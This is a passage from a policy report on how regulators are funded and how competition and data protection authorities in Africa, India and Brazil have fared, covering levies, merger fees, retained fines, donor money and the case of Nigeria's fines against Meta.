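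State money is usually steady and doesn't depend on which cases the agency brings, but it doesn't grow when the agency has more work. A case as long as the European truck cartel's needs funding from thirteen annual budgets. Agencies that depend on ministers for money each year have a reason to prefer cases that ministers like, and to leave other ministries alone.

### Levies on regulated firms

A levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms that pays for their regulator. Britain's data protection fee works like a levy because organisations that handle personal data generally owe it every year, whether or not they deal with the regulator. Since February 2025 the charge has been £52, £78 or £3,763, depending on the organisation's size. ICO's *March 2026 management accounts* (2026) show that the Information Commissioner's Office had £98.0 million in fee income and £7.9 million from the government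 in 2025/26, its last full year before a new commission replaced it.

The fee income comes from so many payers that none has leverage over the regulator. Even the largest company contributes only about 0.004 percent. Ministers do have leverage, because they set the rates. They raised them by about 30 percent in February 2025, which probably explains most of the increase in fee income from £73.8 million the year before.

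A steady income does not make a regulator strict. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, Erdos (2025) notes that the regulator issued no enforcement notices under the UK's version of the GDPR that year, and he sees a severe weakening of regulation. MLex (2026) reports in *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* that the regulator imposed £33.8 million in data protection fines the following year. The comparison is rough because notices and fines are different tools, but the same levy funded the regulator in both years.

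Kenya has a similar system with lower fees. Under its 2021 regulations, most organisations pay 4,000, 16,000 or 40,000 shillings (roughly $30 to $310) to register with the data protection authority for two years. Registration fees give a regulator a financial incentive to find unregistered organisations, which is easier than proving that a registered one has misused data.

Levies become dangerous when a few firms pay most of the money. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees it charged them, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that the office's examiners had recorded serious problems at Washington Mutual for years while their superiors failed to make the bank fix them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

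American banks can also change supervisors by changing their charter, so a strict supervisor may lose income. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), the economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found evidence that banks paying higher fees received more lenient supervision.

### Fees for filings

A filing fee pays for a particular service, most often the review of a merger. Since 1 May 2026, firms in South Africa have paid 220,000 rand for an intermediate merger and 735,000 rand for a large one, according to Webber Wentzel's *South Africa raises merger thresholds*. Both fees rose by a third, the first increase in almost a decade. The trade minister also raised the combined turnover or assets at which firms must notify an intermediate merger, from 600 million rand to 1 billion.

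Raising the fees increases the agency's income, while raising the filing threshold reduces it. If fees rise by a third, filings can fall by a quarter before fee income drops. Reviewing fewer small deals makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but a minister who sets both the fees and the threshold effectively sets the agency's fee income.

Companies can push fees down too. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a bloc of 21 states, has a regional competition authority, now called the COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission. It originally charged merging companies 0.5 percent of their turnover or assets in the region, up to $500,000, a fee that the law firm Hogan Lovells called very high. Debevoise's *African Merger Control Update* (2025) reports that the authority cut the fee in 2015 after businesses objected. An older page from the authority gives the reduced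 rate as 0.1 percent, up to $200,000.

In December 2025, COMESA (2025) adopted rules that keep the 0.1 percent rate but raise the cap to $300,000. Two firms with a combined $100 million in regional turnover would have paid $500,000 under the original rules and $100,000 since 2015. A cap matters most to very large companies. The neighbouring Central African bloc charges 0.25 percent of turnover with no cap, so parties with $1 billion in turnover there would owe $2.5 million.

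Income from merger fees depends on how many companies want to merge. A hypothetical agency might have an income of 100, with 60 from merger fees. If filings fall by 30 percent and the average fee stays the same, the agency loses 18 percent of its income. If salaries take 70 and rent and computers 20, it had only 10 for economists, raids and court cases. Even after cutting all of that, it would be 8 short of covering salaries, rent and computers.

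The regional authority's experience was worse. The table gives amounts in millions of US dollars from the accounts in the COMESA Competition Commission's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). The 2024 figures are unaudited.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger fees | 4.45 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| Contributions from member states | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Fines | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Other | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
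| Total income before interest | 5.51 | 3.83 | 3.74 |
| Interest on savings | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Spending | 3.94 | 4.87 | 6.28 |

Merger fees made up 81 percent of income in 2022. They fell by 37 percent the next year, and total income fell by 30 percent. Filings then recovered to 56 in 2024, up 47.4 percent, according to 256 Business News' *CCC steps up enforcement in 2024 amid rising mergers and consumer cases*. But fee income in the accounts hardly changed, because half of each fee goes to member states, the authority counts its own half as income only when it decides the case, and many of the 2024 filings arrived late in the year.

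The authority had enough savings to spend more in 2023 while earning less. An agency without reserves would have had to cut staff. At the end of 2024 the authority had reserves of $18.3 million, including $5.8 million for a new office building. The rest would have covered two years of spending.

Fee income can also draw an agency towards mergers and away from cartels. The agency collects a merger fee when the parties file, but a cartel investigation costs money for years and may never bring in any. In its 2024 report, the regional authority, which opened in 2013, still acknowledged that cartels may be operating undetected in the region and promised to focus on them in 2025. This fits the theory that fees distort priorities, but cartels are also harder to find because companies don't notify the agency of them as they do with mergers.

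In December 2025, Mexico's National Antimonopoly Commission replaced its flat merger fee with five tiers based on the value of the deal. Ramírez and Rodríguez Baena (2026), in *Mexico’s New Merger Filing Fee Regime*, calculate that the old fee was 247,820 pesos and that the new ones are about 3.5 to 24 times that amount, or roughly $46,000 to $317,000 before tax. They object that a deal's value is a poor guide to how hard it is to review. A foreign company making a large first purchase in Mexico can be charged the top fee even if the deal raises no competition problem.

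Mexico's merger filing fee is due when the parties file, and the outcome doesn't affect it, according to *Mexico Introduces New Merger Filing Fee Framework* (Martínez Osorio, Posada Mendoza and Ahumada Velasco, 2025). This is a good rule because the agency earns the same whether it approves or blocks a merger. One awkward exception is that the parties have to pay again if the agency dismisses their filing as incomplete.

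Mexican law requires the competition agency to use its own revenue to gradually reduce its dependence on the federal budget. This may not make it more independent, because lawmakers can cut its budget as its fee income rises, leaving it no richer and more exposed to a fall in mergers. Ramírez and Rodríguez Baena note that the new revenue will strengthen the agency only if it makes up for any such cuts.

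The law also requires the agency to set the fees itself. The law firm Garrigues reports that the agency gave a 15 percent "sustainability factor" as one reason for the increase. But under the OECD's 2014 principles on the governance of regulators, a regulator should not set its own cost-recovery fees, or decide which activities incur them, without arm's-length oversight.

In COMESA, ministers approved the merger fee, while the competition authority's own board sets the price of extra services. The COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission's *Schedule of Fees* (2026) lists a faster merger review at $120,000 and an advisory opinion at $10,000. Selling faster reviews is risky if the agency doesn't hire more reviewers, because everyone else then waits longer.

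### Fines the agency keeps

Letting an agency keep its fines makes offenders pay for enforcement at no cost to taxpayers. Under COMESA's rules, the regional authority keeps half of each fine, and the national authorities in the affected countries share the other half in proportion to the company's turnover in each. This gives the national authorities a reason to help with regional cases. They must have audit procedures and report every two years on how they use the money, and the regional authority can withhold later payments if they divert it.

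Fines are an unreliable source of income. The regional authority received nothing from them in 2022, $314,914 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. Britain's data protection regulator imposed £33.8 million in fines in 2025/26, of which £18.3 million was still under appeal when it reported.

Letting enforcers keep fines also changes what they do. In *Finders Keepers* (2007), the economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson studied American police forces that could keep property seized in drug cases. Police put more effort into drug crime when they could keep more of the proceeds, but local governments took back much of the money by cutting police budgets. Similarly, a regulator funded by fines has a reason to pursue rich defendants and settle quickly, and it may gain little if the finance ministry deducts the proceeds from its budget.

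Letting an AI regulator keep the fines it collects would seriously distort its enforcement. The most useful order is often to fix a system or withdraw it, but the regulator would earn money from a fine for late paperwork and nothing from such an order. Companies could also argue in court that the regulator profits from finding them guilty.

As a narrow exception, Britain lets its data protection regulator, the ICO, keep up to £7.5 million of its fines a year to cover legal costs. The ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) lists retained fines under their own heading, so outsiders can more easily see how much the regulator relies on them.

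### Donors

The regulations of COMESA (2025) allow its competition authority to accept grants and donations, and allow the authority's chief executive to appoint staff for projects that outside partners fund entirely. A new agency can use such money for training or software that the treasury won't fund.

Donors choose what to support, so an agency may get money for a fashionable programme but none for handling complaints. Donors can also withdraw their money for reasons unrelated to the agency. In March 2025 the US government announced that it was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, after a six-week review. An agency that pays its investigators from grants can lose those staff in the middle of a case.

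The danger is greatest when the donor is a company that the agency may have to regulate, now or soon. Google's money for Nigeria's AI strategy raises this issue. Unlike a levy, a gift is voluntary, so the company can stop giving at any time. A simple rule would bar regulators from accepting money from firms within their jurisdiction except through compulsory charges.

### Should AI companies pay for their overseer?

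Sunstein suggests that his proposed federal AI commission "might be funded by AI companies", though he leaves the question open. Hadfield and Clark's plan for private regulators would give companies much more leverage than a levy would, because each company could switch to another regulator.

A levy has advantages for AI oversight. Engineers who can test advanced models are expensive, and a government short of money may prefer to hire teachers or nurses. A levy also grows with the industry, and the companies whose products create the regulator's work pay for that work. The main difficulty is that very few companies build the most advanced models.

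In an invented example, a levy raises 30 million a year, and three AI firms pay 70 percent of it, or 7 million each. If one leaves the country, the regulator loses 23 percent of its budget and would have to raise everyone else's bill by 30 percent to make up the loss. The two remaining large firms would then pay about 9.1 million each and might consider leaving too. If the largest firm instead pays 40 percent of the levy, its exit costs the regulator 12 million, and the other bills have to rise by two-thirds.

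The firm doesn't have to threaten anyone. Washington Mutual paid a smaller share of its supervisor's funding than any of the three equal firms in this example, and the supervisor still failed to control it. The danger is greater in a small country, where a foreign AI company may earn so little that it would lose almost nothing by leaving. It might also keep selling there from abroad and dispute the bill.

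One safeguard is to cap the share of the regulator's budget that any single company can supply. With a 10 percent cap in the example, the three large firms would pay 3 million each, the smaller firms would still pay 9 million together, and the treasury would have to add 12 million. One large firm's exit would then cost the regulator 10 percent of its budget, but ministers would control 40 percent, so the cap would replace some of the companies' leverage with political leverage. A small annual charge on the many organisations that use AI for important decisions, similar to Britain's data protection fee, could replace part of the treasury's share.

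Parliament should set the levy rate or the formula for it in law, so that neither the regulator nor a minister can change a company's bill during a dispute. A levy on AI developers' sales in the country would work better than one on their profits, which could raise very little because many developers have spent more than they earn. The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, but caps the fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

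The EU's experience also shows why a fee's details belong in proper legislation. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to twelve months to correct this.

A budget fixed for three to five years protects the regulator from retaliation through annual budget decisions, and a reserve that covers at least a year of spending protects it when a company that helps fund it leaves. Neither helps if the government controls the agency's head. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve under a formula, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the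 next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

Fines should go to the treasury. Britain has done this since 2012 with its financial regulator, which keeps only enough to cover its enforcement costs. An AI oversight body would also need a way to pay for unexpected litigation, and the OECD principles recommend a defined process for requesting money for major court actions. Without one, a large developer could win an appeal just by prolonging it until the regulator runs out of money.

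## What competition authorities in developing countries have achieved

A regulator's budget matters because it affects whether firms expect to pay for breaking the law. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A fine deters a firm if

p × F > G

where G is what the firm gains by breaking the law, F is the fine, and p is the chance that the firm ends up paying it. The agency must discover the breach, prove it, win any appeal and collect the money, and failure at any stage lets the firm keep its gain.

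Suppose a cartel earns 10 million. If an agency with experienced investigators discovers one cartel in four and wins four cases in five, the cartel has a 20% chance of being fined, so the fine has to exceed 50 million to deter it. If an agency with eight staff discovers one in twenty and wins half its cases, the chance is 2.5%, and the fine has to exceed 400 million, eight times as much.

The law rarely allows fines large enough to deter cartels. In most African countries with a competition law, as in much of the world, the maximum is about 10 percent of turnover. If a cartel member raises its price from 100 to 110, keeps all its customers and sells 110 million worth of goods a year, it gains 10 million a year, or 50 million over five years. The maximum fine is 11 million, which is too little to deter the firm even if it is certain to pay.

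Fines appear to have been low in several African countries. The World Bank's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2016) cites research on four South African cases in which fines averaged 9 percent of the excess profits, compared with 26 percent in the EU. Some other countries had far lower legal limits on fines. The maximum for a cartel was about $99,000 in Kenya and about $5,000 in Zimbabwe. In Malawi it was about $964 or the gain from the offence, and a fine equal to the gain is too small to deter offenders if some escape paying.

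The formula leaves out other consequences of getting caught. Customers can sue, managers can go to prison in countries that treat cartels as a crime (South Africa has since 2016), and the cartel usually ends. Low fines therefore suggest weak deterrence, but an agency that imposes them may still do a lot of good.

### Staff and money

South Africa's resources for competition enforcement are exceptional in Africa. When the World Bank and the African Competition Forum, a network of the continent's agencies, surveyed 23 authorities in 2015, South Africa had 132 staff working on competition, while nine authorities had fewer than ten. The average annual budget was about $3 million, or $1.4 million without South Africa, which implies that South Africa had more than half of the total. Seven authorities had less than $0.5 million each.

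Only about 32 percent of African authorities' staff worked on competition, compared with 68 percent in a sample of established authorities elsewhere, partly because many African agencies also handle consumer complaints. African authorities' budget per technical employee was about a third of the level elsewhere.

These figures are about a decade old and probably lower than today's, since African budgets grew by at least 39 percent between 2009 and 2014. But the gap was too wide for ordinary growth to have closed it.

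A small staff limits an agency most visibly in surprise searches. To search a cartel of four firms, investigators need to enter at least four offices on the same morning, before anyone can warn the others. An agency of eight would need its entire staff to send two people to each office. At least 16 African authorities had the legal power to carry out such searches, but few had used it.

### How South Africa broke the bread cartel

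In South Africa the Competition Commission investigates, the Competition Tribunal decides cases, and the Competition Appeal Court hears appeals.

In December 2006, small bread distributors in the Western Cape complained to the commission that the large bakeries had all cut distributors' discounts at the same time. One of the bakeries, Premier, confessed in return for immunity and described a wider cartel that also covered other parts of the country and flour milling.

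Two other members of the cartel settled, Tiger Brands in 2007 for about 99 million rand and Foodcorp in 2009 for about 45 million. Pioneer denied the charges and lost before the tribunal, which fined it 196 million rand (about $26 million) in February 2010. Later that year Pioneer agreed to pay another 500 million rand to settle related cases, including the one on flour, and to temporarily cut some of its prices.

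According to a study cited by the World Bank, the cartel operated from 1996 to 2007 and overcharged independent bakeries for flour by 7 to 42 percent. The distributors who had complained had more trouble getting compensation than the commission had imposing fines. They spent years in court over whether they could sue as a group, and in 2013 the Constitutional Court let them apply again for permission to do so.

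The commission instead found its cement cartel through research, which showed that cement prices had doubled since 2001 and that the producers raised them together every six months, although their costs and sales did not move in step. The commission opened an investigation in 2008 and searched the offices of the four main producers in 2009. One of them, PPC, confessed. Lafarge and AfriSam settled, paying 6 and 3 percent respectively of a year's cement sales in southern Africa.

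Those fines were small, but by one estimate customers saved between $425 million and $547 million from 2010 to 2013. That was probably several times the commission's running costs in those years. An agency that deters poorly can still be a good investment if it ends a few large cartels.

South Africa's leniency programme, which began in 2004, had received 514 applications by 2016. Mauritius had received two, and no other African country had received any. A leniency policy does little for an agency that has never raided a firm, because firms have no reason to fear discovery. South African construction companies had good reason to fear it by 2011, when the competition commission offered them lower fines for disclosing the tenders they had rigged. Fifteen firms settled in 2013, and the industry paid $116 million in fines that year.

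### South Africa's record in court

South Africa's competition commission has had more success with companies that settle than with those that contest its cases. It did prove that South African Airways had paid travel agents in a way that drew passengers away from rival airlines. In 2014 the tribunal fined the chemicals company Sasol 534 million rand for excessive pricing, but the appeal court overturned the decision a year later. Excessive pricing is hard for any agency to prove because it requires working out what a fair price would have been.

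A South African cartel case over scrap metal went wrong because of delay. In 2009 the commission accused four steel companies of fixing the price they paid for scrap between 1998 and 2008, allegedly by using the same pricing formula (Creamer Media, 2025). Scaw had asked for leniency, and ArcelorMittal South Africa and Columbus Stainless admitted liability and settled. Cape Gate denied the charge. The tribunal finished hearing the case against Cape Gate in June 2019 but did not rule against the company until August 2025.

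On 1 June 2026 the appeal court set that decision aside and sent the case to a new panel. *Judges lash ‘egregious’ Competition Tribunal* (Rose, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the delay amounted to "a serious dereliction of duty". The tribunal's chair had blamed Covid and a shortage of staff, while the members who heard the case blamed settlement talks between Cape Gate and the commission. The judges found that no such talks had taken place. Cape Gate's law firm, Fairbridges, stresses that the court objected both to the delay and to what happened during those six years, which had made the decision unfair and irrational.

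The chair, Mondo Mazwai, told the columnist that the tribunal took the criticism seriously and that limited capacity had contributed to the delay. Rose wants the minister to examine the tribunal's leadership closely. Both could be right, because a shortage of members is a better explanation for the slow decision than for the two incompatible excuses.

By August 2026 the commission had taken the dispute to the Constitutional Court (Visser, 2026, *Cape Gate cartel case heads to ConCourt*). The companies that cooperated with the investigation settled long ago, but the one that fought has no valid decision against it 17 years after the case began. If other firms notice this, fewer of them will settle. The commission had done its part by 2019 and the delay was at the tribunal, so hiring more investigators would not have helped.

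### Agencies with fewer resources, and India

Malawi's commission was among those that reported limited resources as a handicap. It found that companies hired to transport and store the output of the country's only sugar producer were restricting competition, and it ordered the main one to stop. The commission worried that the company would ignore the order or win an appeal, so it also ran a campaign to explain the law to the sugar industry and coordinated closely with the ministry of industry and trade. The distribution system opened up. This is a sensible approach for a weak agency, although it depends on the ministry's support.

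After a complaint in 2012, Zambia's competition commission fined two companies $20 million. It had concluded from seized documents that they had divided up the supply of fertiliser to a government programme for small farmers. One researcher estimated that ending the arrangement would have saved about $21 million, so even this large fine would have only roughly matched the companies' gain. The companies won before the tribunal and again in the High Court, and by 2016 the commission had appealed to the Supreme Court.

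A court in Egypt fined the country's largest steel maker 200 million Egyptian pounds for abusing its dominant position, but a higher court reduced the fine to 20.5 million in 2016. A fine deters a firm less if the firm expects an appeal court to cut it by nine-tenths.

India has a much larger economy and a more active agency, but it has had similar trouble. In June 2012 the Competition Commission of India fined eleven cement producers more than 60 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion at the time. An appeal tribunal cancelled the decision in 2015 because the commission's chairman had signed it without attending the hearing. The commission heard the case again and imposed nearly the same fines in 2016. The appeal tribunal upheld them in 2018, and the companies appealed to the Supreme Court, which let them deposit a tenth of the fines while they waited.

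South Africa's cement case ended much sooner, though the companies paid much less. The commission had PPC's confession and settled with two other companies within about two years, so it never had to defend a large fine in court. A confession probably helps an agency more than a high maximum fine does, because a company that has admitted the facts has little left to appeal.

### Why young agencies start with mergers

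In 2013 and 2014, 15 African authorities completed 1,216 merger reviews but only 42 cases on cartels and other agreements between competitors. South Africa accounted for half of the 42, and five of the authorities completed none.

The imbalance has practical causes. Companies that want to merge need permission, so they come to the agency with their documents and answer questions quickly. The review has a deadline, so the agency can plan its work. If the companies are foreign, officials in Brussels or Washington have often examined the same deal already. Merger filings also bring in fees, as the COMESA accounts show.

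An agency's staff learn from merger reviews which firms compete in markets such as cement or banking, and which own shares in one another. They can use this knowledge later when they investigate cartel complaints.

An agency that starts with merger review may never move on to other work. Most mergers are harmless, so a year of reviews can produce a long list of approvals and little benefit to consumers. Indian officials have fined companies for notifying mergers improperly but have almost never blocked one, according to the Conversable Economist essay. Approvals are weak evidence of an agency's quality, since careful and careless agencies would both clear most deals.

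Merger conditions also create work that lasts for years. Schutters (2026), in *Competition Commission kicks Rhodes merger can back at Premier after Tulbagh closure*, reports a dispute over Premier's takeover of the food company RFG. Premier is the firm that confessed in the bread case. The commission objected in October 2026, after a closure in the fruit-growing town of Tulbagh, and Premier could face a fine of 2.1 billion rand. Premier says it has complied. South African law makes jobs part of merger review, so the commission has to monitor what companies do with their factories after the deal.

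### Nigeria and Meta

In July 2024 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million after a 38-month joint investigation with the country's data protection regulator. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights* reported that the commission listed five kinds of violation, including sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation.

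According to the law firm Templars (2024), the FCCPC also found that Meta had treated Nigerians differently from users elsewhere, stored their data abroad unlawfully, and engaged in tying, which means making customers take one thing to get another. The FCCPC relied on a 2018 statute that covers both competition and consumer protection, and on penalty regulations from 2020. Besides fining Meta, it ordered the company to comply with Nigeria's data protection law.

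Meta's appeal raised the same question that Facebook had raised in Germany, whether a competition agency may rule on privacy. In April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal ruled that it may. According to FCCPC's *Violations* (2025), the commission's statement on the ruling, the tribunal held that the 2018 statute gives the FCCPC authority even in industries that another body regulates. It also found that Meta had received a fair hearing and that Meta's privacy policy broke Nigerian law. The tribunal upheld the fine and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, but cancelled one of the commission's orders for lack of a legal basis.

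Babatunde Irukera, who led the commission's legal team, had been its chief executive for most of the investigation, until President Bola Tinubu dismissed him in January 2024. The case he had built continued after his dismissal, which is to the agency's credit.

The tribunal gave Meta 60 days to pay, as Nairametrics (2025) reported. Meta had called the regulators' demands unrealistic and threatened to withdraw its services from Nigeria, but the FCCPC dismissed the threat as an attempt to turn the public against the commission. The deadline passed in June 2025, and Meta kept its services running there. Two months later, Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) could not establish whether Meta had paid, because the commission had no update and the company did not reply. In September 2026 Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC, according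 to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

Nigeria's data protection commission, the FCCPC's partner in the joint investigation, had meanwhile opened its own case. In February 2025, after 17 months, it ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million. It also told the company to get express consent before using people's data for targeted advertising, to stop sending data abroad without approval, and to stop collecting data about people who did not use its services.

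Meta argued in court that it had not had a fair hearing. The judge refused at the outset to suspend the orders. On 3 October 2025, the day the court was due to rule, both sides announced that they were settling. The terms were not reported until Premium Times obtained copies, which it described in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026).

The commission gave up the fine and set aside all its orders. Meta admitted nothing, paid the commission's lawyers and promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection. Most of its other promises repeated what Nigerian law already required of it. A data protection lawyer, Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, told the newspaper that the agreement weakened the commission's earlier action.

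The commission's spokesman defended the deal as remediation, saying that correcting breaches and raising awareness mattered as well as fines. That approach is reasonable, because a regulator may do more good by securing a promise now than by waiting ten years for a judgment. But the commission gave up specific orders for vague promises on the day it might have learned whether those orders were lawful.

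In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme called the Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection. Its aims include strengthening "institutional capacity", according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). A regulator invites suspicion when it accepts support from a company it has just investigated, regardless of the programme's results.

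Other cases against Meta went through the Nigerian courts in 2026. In June a Lagos court struck down the advertising regulator's 60 billion naira penalty against Facebook's Nigerian company because the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing (Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026)).

In September a different Lagos court ruled for a campaign group and five individuals who had sued Meta over targeted advertising. The judge held that accepting general terms of service is not consent to profiling, and ordered the company to prove within eight weeks that its Nigerian operations comply with the law. The claimants had asked for $200 million, and the judge awarded them $100,000. The judgment came 254 days after they filed, and Meta can still appeal (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads,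 must pay $100,000*).

| Who acted against Meta | Amount sought | Position by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and consumer commission | $220 million | Tribunal upheld the fine; settlement talks under way |
| Data protection commission | $32.8 million | Commission gave up the fine in a settlement |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira | Court struck down the penalty |
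| Campaign group and five users | $200 million | Court awarded $100,000 |

Three Nigerian regulators had demanded a total of about $290 million from Meta, and there was no public sign that it had paid any of it. Nigeria had little trouble with the early stages of enforcement. The conduct was visible in WhatsApp's terms, and the competition commission won nearly every point before the tribunal. Collecting the money from a company based abroad was harder.

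The private claimants obtained a ruling on whether Meta may profile Nigerians for advertising without asking them, a question the data protection commission had left undecided when it settled. The award was small, but future claimants can cite the ruling's reasoning, which they cannot do with a settlement that contains no admission.

India's competition commission also fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, in November 2024 over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine a year later but removed a five-year ban on sharing WhatsApp data with other Meta businesses for advertising. In February 2026 Meta and WhatsApp were asking the Supreme Court of India (2026) to suspend directions that the tribunal had added in December. Nigeria's fine was almost nine times as large as India's but has not brought faster compliance.

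### COMESA and shared enforcement

Small countries can share the cost of an agency. The members of COMESA, the eastern and southern African bloc, have a regional authority that reviews mergers affecting more than one of them, so a company buying a rival with business in eight member countries makes one filing instead of up to eight. Under rules that COMESA adopted in December 2025, companies must now also wait for clearance before they complete a deal.

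The finances alone are a good argument for this. The regional authority spent $6.3 million in 2024, while the seven African authorities with budgets below $0.5 million in the World Bank's survey had less than $3.5 million combined.

Cross-border cartels are a better argument for regional enforcement. The southern African cement producers had agreed that PPC would supply Botswana and AfriSam would supply Namibia. An official in either country would have seen one main supplier and no obvious conspiracy. The evidence was in South Africa, where investigators could search the head offices. COMESA could not have dealt with that cartel, since none of the three countries is a member, but similar cartels could exist among its members.

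The shared regional authority still needs national officials to find witnesses and enter premises, so it can do little in a country where the national agency exists in law but does not function. It also answers to governments, because a council of ministers from the member states appoints its board.

The West African Economic and Monetary Union chose a more centralised design. Since 2003 its commission alone has had the power to decide competition cases, and national authorities in its eight member states mostly investigate on its behalf. This prevents conflicting decisions, but if the regional body is slow or short of staff, no national agency can step in. COMESA's members keep their own laws for domestic cases, which is safer while the regional authority is still growing.

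### Evidence on the effects of competition law

Countries with active competition authorities tend to be richer, but this does not show that the authorities made them richer. Rich countries can afford better agencies. Governments also tend to pass competition laws in the same years in which they privatise companies, cut tariffs and reform their courts, often because a lender or trading partner asked for all of these reforms. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore attribute the effects of all the reforms to the competition law.

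Hiau Looi Kee and Bernard Hoekman (2007), in *Imports, Entry and Competition Law as Market Disciplines*, studied industries in 42 countries over 18 years. They compared how competition laws, import tariffs and barriers to new firms affected markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs. Competition law had no significant direct effect on markups, but industries in countries with such a law tended to have more domestic firms, which could lower markups over time. The study mostly measured whether a country had a law, so its findings may reflect the effect of having a law more than the effect of enforcing it.

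In *Competition Policy and Productivity Growth*, Paolo Buccirossi and colleagues (2013) scored the quality of competition institutions and enforcement in 12 rich countries and compared the scores with productivity growth in 22 industries from 1995 to 2005. Better competition policy was associated with faster growth, and the link was stronger for the design of institutions and for action against cartels and abuse of dominance than for merger control. If that holds in poorer countries, which the study did not cover, most African agencies have put most of their effort into work with a weaker link to productivity growth. The study also relied on statistical techniques to argue that policy caused the growth.

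*Antitrust Policies and Profitability in Nontradable Sectors* (Besley, Fontana and Limodio, 2021) makes a cleverer comparison, between firms that face foreign competition and firms that don't. Foreign rivals limit a shirt maker's profits whether or not the country has a competition authority, but construction and local bus services can't be imported. If competition policy works, it should reduce profit margins mainly in the second kind of business. The paper finds this pattern in data on more than 12 million firms in 94 countries. The comparison largely removes the effect of general differences between well-run and badly run countries, since these would affect both kinds of firm.

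Honest administration could also produce part of this pattern, because a government that issues building permits honestly will lower profits in construction but have little effect on those of shirt makers. The study is still the best evidence that the link is more than a by-product of wealth.

Estimates from single cases give a better idea of the size of the effects. In South Africa, a cartel in precast concrete overcharged customers by 17 to 28 percent in one province and 51 to 57 percent in another. A World Bank study cited in *Breaking Down Barriers* found that tackling cartels in wheat, maize flour, poultry and medicines together would cut South Africa's poverty rate by 0.4 percentage points, lifting more than 200,000 people out of poverty. In Kenya, the competition authority persuaded Safaricom, the dominant mobile money company, to stop barring its agents from working for rivals. The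 World Bank estimated savings of about $33 million a year, but that estimate assumes a 10 percent fall in prices.

These estimates are all biased because researchers study the cartels that agencies caught. They are little help in judging what an authority with nine staff achieves in a typical year, when it may not catch any. The Conversable Economist essay concludes that Brazil's competition laws do not seem to have had much effect, and Brazil has far more resources than most African countries.

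### Borrowing European rules

Critics argue that African agencies make their problems worse by copying the most ambitious European laws. *Africa's Imitation Game in Competition Law*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the agencies invest heavily in writing rules and too little in the ability to apply them, resulting in mimicry. The centre, an American think tank generally sceptical of strict regulation of large technology companies, gives three examples: COMESA's new regime for "gatekeepers" (powerful digital platforms), which follows the EU's Digital Markets Act; Nigeria's case against Meta; and South Africa's enforcement against digital platforms.

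The World Bank found that at least ten African countries prohibit suppliers from setting their retailers' prices in all circumstances, even when the supplier's market share is too small to harm anyone. An agency with nine staff should not work on such cases. Supervising gatekeeper platforms also takes continuous work, because someone has to check every year whether they have complied. COMESA's competition authority spends in a year what a large technology company can spend on one lawsuit.

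ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria*, an analysis by a freedom of expression group, views the Nigerian decision much more favourably. It praises the FCCPC for recognising the link between protecting people's rights and protecting competition, and notes that authorities elsewhere have reached similar decisions. On this view, Nigeria was joining an international debate, and its lawyers could use arguments that Germany's competition authority had already tested in court.

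Copying a rule can also save a weak agency work. To prove that a firm has abused its dominance, an agency normally has to define a market and show that the firm dominates it and that its conduct harmed competition, which takes economists and good data. A rule in the style of the Digital Markets Act lists forbidden practices, so the agency only has to show that a designated platform did one of them. Such a rule is harder to monitor, but violations are easier to prove in court, where the agencies of Zambia, Egypt and India lost or waited longest.

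The critics have a stronger case about funding than about European legal models. Nigeria's tribunal accepted most of the commission's reasoning, so European ideas did not cause the long wait for payment. South Africa's scrap metal case, an ordinary cartel charge, failed because a panel took six years to write its decision. Both countries would have faced the same difficulties with simpler laws. A government that can afford only one improvement should probably pay for tribunal members before it adopts a new digital code.

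## What data protection authorities in developing countries have achieved

Data protection authorities in developing countries are mostly younger than the competition authorities in the same countries and have more organisations to supervise, because every clinic, school and ministry keeps records on people. Brazil's ANPD is the best documented example. In six years it has grown from a small office inside the presidency into a regulator with more staff than its French counterpart. A bill before Congress would also make it the coordinator of AI oversight.

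### Brazil's agency and its borrowed staff

Brazil passed its data protection law in August 2018, but its data protection agency, the ANPD, began work only in November 2020, when President Jair Bolsonaro appointed its first head, army reserve colonel Waldemar Ortunho. According to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), the agency started with 36 posts, and everyone who worked there was on loan from another public body. The agency could decide cases without anyone's approval, but the presidency supplied its budget, office services and contracts.

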